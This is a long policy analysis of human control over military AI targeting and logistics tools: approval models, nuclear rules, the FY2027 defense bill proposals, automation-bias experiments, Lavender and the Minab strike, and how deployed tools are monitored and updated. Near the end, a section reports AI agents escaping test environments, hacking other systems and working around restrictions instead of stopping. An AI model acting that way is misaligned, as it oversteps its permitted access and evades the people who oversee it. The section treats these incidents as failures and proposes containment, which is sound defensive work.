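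The commander should see the evidence and the doubts, not just a score. Suppose the tool correctly flags 95% of warehouses that hold launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a region with 5,000 warehouses, ten of which hold launchers, it flags about 9.5 of the ten and about 50 of the remaining 4,990. The chance that a flagged warehouse really holds launchers is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 49.9) ≈ 16%

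or about one in six. A screen that showed "95%" beside the warehouse would badly mislead the commander, even though the tool had performed exactly as its makers promised. It would be more honest to show the one-in-six figure, the photographs with their dates, and the best innocent explanation for the trucks.

Whether an attack under way can be stopped depends on the weapon. A pilot can turn back, and some missiles can receive new instructions in flight, but nobody can recall an unguided rocket. The order should therefore name the last moment at which someone can stop the attack and the person who will be watching then. If that person is silent or the radio link is lost, this should not count as consent.

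Finally, the logs have to record what the commander saw as well as the approval. If a report showing children at the warehouse arrives an hour later, investigators need to know that it was not in the file when the commander gave approval. The logs should also include rejected nominations, so that reviewers can work out how often officers accept the tool's proposals. A rate of 998 in 1,000 needs a closer look, because the tool may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on this question.

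### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

The directive permits a person to control an attack by approving it beforehand, by watching and vetoing, or by setting limits within which the weapon acts alone.

Approval before each attack gives a person the chance to catch a mistake before it harms anyone, and it leaves no doubt about who decided. It suits targets that don't move, such as the warehouse. Its weakness is that reviewers may have too little time for each nomination. An officer who reviews 240 nominations in a 12-hour shift has three minutes for each. If better software triples the nominations and the staff stays the same, the officer has one minute. The commander can prevent this by capping nominations or adding reviewers, but both give up some of the speed for which the Department bought the software.

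*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require a minimum decision time. It would let commanders waive the minimum and would exempt defenses that must react at once. ARI argues that an operator with less than a few seconds becomes a rubber stamp. A few seconds is enough to notice that the software has marked an ambulance as a target, but not nearly enough to check who lives beside a warehouse. A sensible minimum would therefore have to vary with the target.

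Supervision with a veto is meant for attacks that come too fast for a person to approve each shot. A missile that appears 25 kilometers from a ship and flies at 800 meters per second arrives in about 31 seconds. If ten arrive together, the crew has about three seconds for each. An officer can't approve every shot at that rate, but can watch the whole airspace and stop the guns if an airliner strays into it. The most serious risk is usually that a missile gets through, and the guns are aimed at objects rather than people. The directive exempts roughly this case from senior review. The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacking a town, where the commander normally has time to wait.

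Limits set in advance work even when the enemy jams the radio link. A commander might send a drone to attack any air-defense radar that transmits inside a ten-kilometer square during the next two hours. The commander has exercised judgment, but the situation can change after launch. For example, an enemy crew could drive its radar into a hospital parking lot. Less can change when the area is smaller, the time is shorter and the target is more distinctive, so an attack confined to a patch of open sea for 20 minutes is easier to justify than one allowed anywhere in a city for a day. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare excluded control through advance limits more plainly than it excluded other forms of control.

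A commander can combine these forms by approving a specific target, letting the weapon navigate to it autonomously, and keeping an officer on the link who can abort the attack. Approval beforehand should remain the rule for planned attacks near civilians, because there is usually time to get it.

### Nuclear weapons

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and military personnel must authenticate and carry out the order. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human action. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping,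 affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

All of these are statements of policy. Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for nuclear weapons, a new administration can write a new posture review, and the fiscal 2025 provision states a policy but does not expressly forbid anything. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

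The ban would be firmer than the 2022 commitment but narrower, because that commitment also covered the actions that inform the President. Suppose warning software mistakes a cluster of satellite launches for an attack, and the President has ten minutes to respond. The ban would be satisfied because a human still makes the decision, even if that decision is based on the software's error. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June in a U.S. bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

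A wider ban would be harder to write because radar and satellite warning systems already depend on computers to sort real signals from noise, and better software might prevent a false alarm. One workable compromise would allow AI in warning systems but require a second, independent sensor and a human analyst to confirm any report of an attack before it reaches the President as fact.

### The proposals for fiscal 2027

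The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. Most of its language on force follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The committee also took large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim as keeping human authority over lethal force.

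The committee's text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end an attack. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind each target selected. The text would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository would help most with software like Maven, if they apply to it. The text also adds another undefined standard, that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

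The *HALO Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Senate by Adam Schiff, comes closer to covering target nomination. It includes systems that use AI to generate, prioritize or recommend targets, as well as those that engage them, and provides for individuals accountable for each system. But it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a separate tool that only produces a target list might not be covered, depending on how broadly officials read "weapon system".

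A Republican and two Democrats in the House introduced a stand-alone bill on 17 July, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) first reported. It would require the Department to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Any intentionally lethal use would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", an officer who only watches could satisfy this requirement. Missile defense would be exempt.

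For five years, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would also require commanders to verify the weapon's targets using a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios describes this as a check against a non-AI source, but the bill's wording is less strict. The drone photograph from which the software drew its conclusion might qualify, since a camera took it. To work as intended, the clause would need to require a source that the software had not already used.

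The Senate committee's provisions advanced slowly. The bill the committee reported on 15 June, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), addresses autonomous weapons and AI policy in section 1647 and human oversight of force in section 1653. On 14 July a motion to limit debate on taking up the bill failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the final version, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

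Negotiators produced a compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) leads with the bill's $1.14 trillion total and the absence of limits on the war with Iran. The bill's first two titles, on procurement and research, include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a section on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports.

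Those titles do not show what happened to the Senate's rules on human judgment or its nuclear ban (sections 1647 and 1653), because the Senate bill placed both in a different part, among its cyber and AI provisions. Neither is confirmed to have survived. Until matching sections appear in a signed law, the brigade's operations section should treat them as proposals and work under the 2023 directive, the law of war and its commander's orders.

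## Whether human approval works in practice

An inspector cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether an officer who accepts nearly every target the tool nominates still reads the files. Reading them matters only when the tool is wrong, so the inspector has to ask whether the officer could have caught a bad nomination and whether catching it would have stopped the strike.

### What makes an approval a decision

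When an AI tool nominates a warehouse as a target because it may hold rocket launchers, the officer who checks the nomination needs time to read the file, some information that the tool did not use, and the skill to tell a rocket launcher from a seed drill in a grainy night picture.

The officer must face no penalty or pressure for refusing to approve a strike. If the commander asks every evening why the number of strikes fell, the officer will learn to approve doubtful cases without being ordered to.

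The officer also has to know when the tool fails. An officer who knows that the tool often mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes in infrared pictures can check those nominations more closely. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help much, because the officer cannot use it to decide which of today's 40 nominations to doubt.

Researchers study two ways people misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the advice despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

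### Experiments with AI advice

The largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

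Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Participants also deferred to human advisers, and an extensively tested human analyst changed more minds than an extensively tested AI.

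*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the paper's adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

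Both groups seemed to reject good advice far more often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these figures are hard to interpret. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet it counted 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it had included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If it did include them all, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

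The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The comparison with civilians cannot show that military training produced these results, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before they arrive.

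Two Israeli experiments came closer to real targeting. In them, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross 2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution), reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. The study found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is only one study and has clear limitations.

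This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically favor a machine over a colleague, but weaker evidence that they catch a machine's mistakes. An officer who approved 70% of human nominations and 60% of AI ones, choosing at random in both cases, would show an aversion to AI but still approve 60% of the AI's mistaken nominations. Similarly, explanations that make people more willing to accept AI advice help only if the advice is right.

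In an Australian study, AI labels had hardly any effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 short film clips through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In each clip, the trainee had to decide whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference.

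The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. Ignoring the labels kept false ones from doing harm but also lost the benefit of correct ones. In one series of clips, trainees made the wrong decision more often when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and a correct label did not detectably reduce these errors. With only 81 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

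In other experiments, people often deferred to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people judged whether figures in images were enemies or civilians, then received unreliable advice from a robot. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. The images were hard to read, whereas the Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera. People probably defer more when they cannot check the answer, which is also when a commander would most want a tool's help.

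All these results come from simplified settings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that most studies used novices and that many simulated the AI. The sessions are also short, and judging ten aircraft or twelve clips is very different from judging six hundred nominations in a week from a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the tool may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

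### AI planners against human planners

The US Air Force has compared AI and human planners in a series of trials called DASH. The planners write "courses of action", which set out, for example, which aircraft should attack a target, by what route and with what support.

In the second trial, in summer 2025, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude gave those figures to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a plan might pair a heat-seeking weapon with a target under thick cloud.

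The software did much better in the third trial. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who needed about 19 minutes. The organizers saw no hallucinations (invented facts). Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools as a starting point, although some of their answers were only "about 80% solutions".

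Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. The unclassified data were unfamiliar to both the people and the software. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so that its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps toward a plan that a unit can carry out.

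Even with those caveats, the result weakens any argument that unaided human judgment is the safe option, because people under pressure produced invalid plans about half the time. A commander who banned the software would still have to catch invalid plans made by people.

Even with a 97% validity rate, review is still needed because the software offers many plans at once. If each plan has a 3% chance of being invalid and the errors are independent, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one invalid plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The published accounts do not report how often the operators spotted the invalid plans, which a commander would need to know to judge the approval step.

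### Two old failures in opposite directions

US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and killed both crew members, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and established practice led crews to default to the automated settings.

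A person approved the first of these shots and had the authority to refuse. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had little independent information, because the Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed and missing communications equipment left them with a poorer picture of the airspace than other units had. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, so they had little reason to expect this kind of mistake.

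In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A rule telling crews to be more skeptical of automation might have prevented the Patriot deaths, but it would not have saved the airliner's passengers.

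### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after October 2023. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that the military knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. Responsible Statecraft also relays a claim that officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member the system flagged.

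The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently before a strike. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of approvals in seconds was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

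The military has not published the approval logs, the only records that could show how long reviewers took. Giving reviewers more time would help if officers skimmed the files, but it would change little if commanders had agreed to accept doubtful identifications, because careful reviewers following their orders would still have approved the wrong people.

### The 2026 war with Iran

US forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The role of Anthropic's Claude inside Maven is less certain. The Decoder relays press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times (2026) reports that Claude did not directly create targets and instead worked with Maven to identify points of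 interest. Both accounts could be true if people later turned those points into targets.

A missile also hit a primary school in the city of Minab on the first day, in the war's best-known targeting failure. The strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, and more than 170 people in total, according to Klare. The New York Times reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The reported findings included outdated targeting data, and Human Rights Watch (2026) said they showed a violation of the laws of war, not a blameless mistake. Five months after the strike, the Department had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, so the public account depends heavily on unnamed officials.

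After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, investigators examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times. Members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it, Common Dreams reported. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites anonymous sources who blamed people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that the relevant computer systems did not share information.

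If these accounts are right, more time to review each target would not have saved the school. Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. The newer pictures showed added walls and a separate entrance. Whether or not an AI proposed the target, the reviewers lacked independent, current information.

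Some testimony from the same war is favorable. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Conley is a well-placed witness, but he leads the organization that used the tool, and his claim is not a measured comparison with crews who lacked it.

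### How many staff hours review takes

If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and an officer spends 20 seconds reviewing each, the review takes about 5.6 hours, which one person can do in a shift. At ten minutes each, it takes about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

Suppose also that 10% of the nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch half of those. Then 50 wrong nominations pass every day. If the reviewers approve all 900 correct ones, about one approved target in 19 is wrong.

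| Nominations a day | Review of each | Staff hours | Eight-hour shifts | Wrong nominations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 50 to 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes by each of two people | 333 | 42 | 25 to 50 |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 33 | Just over 4 | 10 |

All these inputs are illustrative. The 10% error rate matches the one +972's sources gave for Lavender, but nobody has published such a rate for Maven. The share of errors that reviewers catch is a guess. The first row assumes that officers who take 20 seconds catch no more than those who take ten minutes.

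A large military could probably staff human review of 1,000 strikes a day, although Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify that many targets. At ten minutes per target, the reviews would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. That would roughly double the staff of the 20-person targeting cell in the Army's Maven exercises, though the total would still be far below the 2,000 people of 2003.

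The number of strikes in one day is also weak evidence of how much time reviewers had, because planners may study a fixed site such as a radar station for months before a war begins. The risk is that the information in the file goes out of date, as seems to have happened in Minab.

### Testing the remedies

A commander can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as in the supply assistant's trial, but among real nominations in daily work. Airports do something similar, using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. With 20 planted cases a day, a headquarters would have 100 after five days, enough for a rough estimate.

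Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, because they would no longer see a tool that is almost always right. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the review by Lyell and Coiera, which did not test planted military targets. The cases have to be realistic, with outdated pictures and plausible intercepts, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. The software must also remove every planted case before anyone writes a strike order.

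A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the 100 wrong nominations, 25 pass. If both read the same outdated file, they will probably miss the same ones, and nearly 50 pass despite twice the work. In the Minab case, a second reviewer would have added little without newer pictures. Giving the second reviewer different sources and hiding the first reviewer's verdict would work better.

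Two reviewers who trained on the same AI tool may both miss what it misses. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped helping them. Some reviewers should therefore learn the job without the tool.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. For the warehouse, the screen would first show the pictures and reports without the tool's score, and the analyst would enter "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell". The log would then show how often analysts changed their answer after seeing the score.

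The aircraft experiments used this method, because participants answered before they received advice. Their fairly low rates of automation bias may not apply to a tool that shows its answer first. But people in the robot experiments also answered first, and most still deferred. Recording a person's first answer shows when they defer, but may not stop them from deferring.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a civilian experiment, tested prompts that make people think before they accept an AI's writing plan. The researchers planted errors in some of the plans and drafts. A prompt about the plan's assumptions improved people's accuracy, but the effect varied by task. Because office writing is very different from military targeting, this result supports little more than a trial of such prompts.

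Limits on volume have the most predictable effect because it can be calculated. A cap of 200 nominations a day cuts the work to about four shifts and, at the same error and catch rates, lets 10 wrong nominations pass instead of 50. However, if the software keeps the 200 nominations with the highest scores, it will also keep the wrong ones that it scored highest.

Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit volume, which would apply even if reviewers caught every mistake. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets simply because they could not find more. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process might find 100 targets in a year, while AI could generate 50 a day. Total destruction could therefore be far greater even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether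 armies in bitter wars would be much more restrained without the software.

### When slow review costs lives

Delay can also kill people. If the launchers in the warehouse are real and fire tonight, a commander who waits for another drone flight may lose soldiers or a town's residents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes the retired general David Deptula, who said planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. The same article describes Palantir software that combines several sources to show whether civilians are in or near a building. Used this way, AI could make review faster and better.

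Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. If they reject one in ten of the 900 correct nominations each day, 90 real threats survive. A headquarters that counts only wrongful strikes will push its reviewers to reject more, and it won't see how many real threats they miss. Planted cases can also measure wrongful rejections if they include genuine past targets.

But skipping ten minutes of reading would rarely make an immediate strike possible. Ten minutes is less than one six-thousandth of the 45-day delay, so nearly all of that delay must have come from something other than one officer reading one file, such as waiting for surveillance or a senior decision. Software can shorten those waits without reducing the reading time. A crew facing an incoming missile is the exception, because it may not have ten minutes to read.

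At its planned scale, the brigade's target-ranking tool would leave enough time for human review. If it nominates 40 targets a day, one trained officer can review each for ten minutes and finish in six hours and 40 minutes, within a single shift. At 400 a day, the same review would take more than eight shifts, so the commander should set the daily limit before the tool goes into use.

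## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a system

Somebody has to keep checking that every condition of an approval still holds. A daily limit on nominations, for example, protects review only if the staff keep to it. The supply assistant's authorizing official approved one version of the software, used by a dozen named planners on a few database tables, and any of those could change within a week of the approval. The program office therefore has to keep collecting evidence that the assistant works and that people use it only for supply planning. It also needs a way to stop or replace the assistant.

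### What to record and who reads it

For each forecast, the log should include the request, the records the software retrieved, the exact model version, any tool calls, the draft, and the changes the logistics officer made before signing. Three days later, the software can add what each unit actually used. The assistant is unusually easy to monitor because every forecast can be graded against these figures. The office should grade the draft rather than the signed schedule, because the officer's corrections would hide the model's mistakes.

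Staff using a target-ranking tool learn whether a nomination was right only if somebody investigates the site, and they seldom learn anything about the targets they rejected. This makes the record of what people did more important. The draft *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) from Senator Kelly's office would require weapon systems to record operators' actions as well as target data and decision logic. Without a record of operators' actions, an investigator could reconstruct what the software proposed but not how operators responded.

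Someone outside the logistics section should check that use stays in scope. A program can check every request to the assistant, because planners submit requests through a form. On an open chat platform, reviewers have to sample. If 1 request in 100 is out of scope and a reviewer reads 50 random requests a week, the chance of seeing at least one out-of-scope request is 39% in the first week and 87% over four weeks. If only 1 request in 1,000 is out of scope, the four-week chance falls to 18%. Because random sampling finds habitual misuse but mostly misses rare abuse, reviewers should also search for words that suggest out-of-scope use, such as "enemy", and for accounts whose use suddenly changes.

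The office should also repeat its tests on a regular schedule, even if the software has not changed. The brigade may have received new vehicles or moved to a colder place since last year's test cases were written, so the tests should include new cases from the last three months of records. Planting a few errors each month would show whether officers still catch them.

### Signs that a deployment is going wrong

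| Sign | What may have happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | Users have found another job for the tool | Block them, ask what the users need, and send the new task for approval |
| Officers sign more drafts unchanged | The model has improved, or they have stopped reading | Plant known errors and count how many they catch |
| The software reads more tables | An administrator widened its access to fix a problem | Remove the access until someone has rated the combined data |
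| One account is busy day and night | Planners share a login | Close it and give each planner an account |
| Drafts appear in other offices' briefings | The output informs a new decision | Find out who relies on it and review it as that decision requires |
| More refusals or blank answers | The supplier added a restriction, or a data feed broke | Return to the last tested version and compare |

Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. Planners often share a login because the office has taken three weeks to add a new colleague, and punishing them would teach the next group to hide it better. The office should add new users faster as well as end the sharing.

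Thresholds are easier to set before anyone has a reason to argue about them. The office might decide in advance to plant extra errors if the share of drafts signed unchanged rises from 70% to 90%. Making the assistant easier to stop than to restart also helps. A duty officer who sees an absurd forecast at 2 a.m. should be able to switch the assistant off without asking anyone, but the mission owner should have to find the cause before it is turned back on.

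### Why a commercial model does not stay fixed

The official approved a particular model version, but suppliers release new versions several times a year and eventually stop hosting old ones. The company behind the Air Force's eJARVIS changed the underlying models nine times under one authority to operate. A contract can keep the office on the same version, but only for as long as someone will host it. The office should therefore negotiate for notice before hosting ends, and for a period in which it can run the old and new versions side by side.

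Running the old and new versions on the same cases is a sensitive test. Suppose the old version gets 10 of 1,000 past cases wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including 8 that the old one also got wrong. The versions then differ on 14 cases, and the new one is wrong on 12 of them. If the versions were equally good and the cases were independent, the new one would do at least this badly only about 0.6% of the time, which is the chance of getting 12 or more heads in 14 coin tosses. Without the comparison, 20 errors in 1,000 might have looked acceptable.

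An update can also change where a system makes mistakes without changing how many it makes. If the old version made its mistakes on fuel and the new one makes them on spare parts, officers who have learned to check the fuel column will be checking the wrong one.

The software around the model also changes. A developer might add a sentence to the prompt to correct the names of spare parts and accidentally alter how the model rounds fuel figures. The largest increase in risk can come from a change that doesn't touch the model or the prompt, such as an administrator giving the assistant a tool that reserves trucks. A wrong forecast that would previously have produced only a bad draft can then lead the assistant to reserve every truck in the motor pool before an officer has read the forecast.

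### Which changes need a fresh assessment

The division below is a suggestion, not an official rule.

| Change | What to repeat | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | Automated checks | Developers, within limits the authorizing official has set |
| New wording in the prompt | Forecast tests | Mission owner |
| New version of the same model | Forecast and hidden-instruction tests, and a short trial with planners | Authorizing official, or the mission owner within agreed limits |
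| Another supplier's model | All of those, plus a review of hosting, contract and refusals | Authorizing official |
| New data source | Data ratings, alone and combined, and leak tests | Authorizing official |
| New tool or power to act | Attack tests of every action it allows | Authorizing official |
| New climate or kind of operation | Forecast tests in those conditions | Mission owner and commander |
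| New task | Everything, starting with the scope | Authorizing official and commander |

Current rules cover parts of this table. An authority to operate usually lasts at most three years, and the Risk Management Framework requires monitoring throughout. NIST's guide to the framework tells officials to reconsider an authorization after a "significant change", meaning one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The guide's examples include upgraded applications, new types of information and new missions, so a request to rank targets would clearly qualify.

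It is harder to tell whether a new model version needs a new decision. One assessor might say it does because the version is an upgraded application, while another might say it doesn't because security is unchanged, even if the forecasts had become worse. The performance checks in the Department's September 2026 software instruction narrow this gap. Directive 3000.09 has its own trigger for a new review of autonomous weapons, but it probably does not apply to software that only nominates targets.

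The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee draft of May 2026, would give the Department a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, expressly including target development. The policies would have to set timelines for periodic review and procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. The phrase "rapidly fielding" suggests the drafters were at least as worried about slow updates as about bad ones.

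The same draft would require a registry of each AI system's version history, performance and security status. The registry would cover only platforms that serve several parts of the Department, such as GenAI.mil, so the supply assistant's office would have to keep its own.

### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters report. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported work on secret safety measures and lawmakers' criticism of the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the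 impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An official who approves an agent should therefore not accept a network diagram as proof that the agent will stay within the network it shows. People who do not run the agent should control the firewall, and the agent's account should not be able to change it. The test environment needs the same limits as the live system, because testers know least about a new agent when they first switch it on. The office should also record every connection the firewall blocks, because a blocked attempt, though harmless, shows that the agent tried to leave its approved limits.

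SIPRNet, a closed military network, would keep an agent off the public internet, but it also connects many other systems that hold Secret data, so an agent there needs limits on which of them it can reach. The supply assistant poses a smaller problem because it can call only two tools and can connect to only one database and one model.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants more agents and tighter rules for them. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the committee's bill would order a Department-wide ecosystem for using agents "at scale and speed". The bill would also require the Department to develop authoritative security standards for agents, according to the committee's summary. If agents are deployed before those standards are ready, authorizing officials will have to write their own in the meantime.

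### Reporting failures and near misses

Suppose a logistics officer notices that an AI assistant's draft supply plan mistakenly cuts one battalion's fuel by half, corrects it and signs. The error causes no harm, so nobody outside the office hears about it. If the neighboring brigade uses a copy of the assistant, its officer may get the same error the next week and miss it. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. Near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

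No federal program comprehensively tracks AI incidents, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the House draft. That draft would create one for the Department. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
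- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions
- could foreseeably have caused significant harm

The halved forecast would probably count under the last item. A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a response across the Department, within one program or locally. If it needed a Department-wide response, the official would require a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in it were in place before people continued using the system. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if needed.

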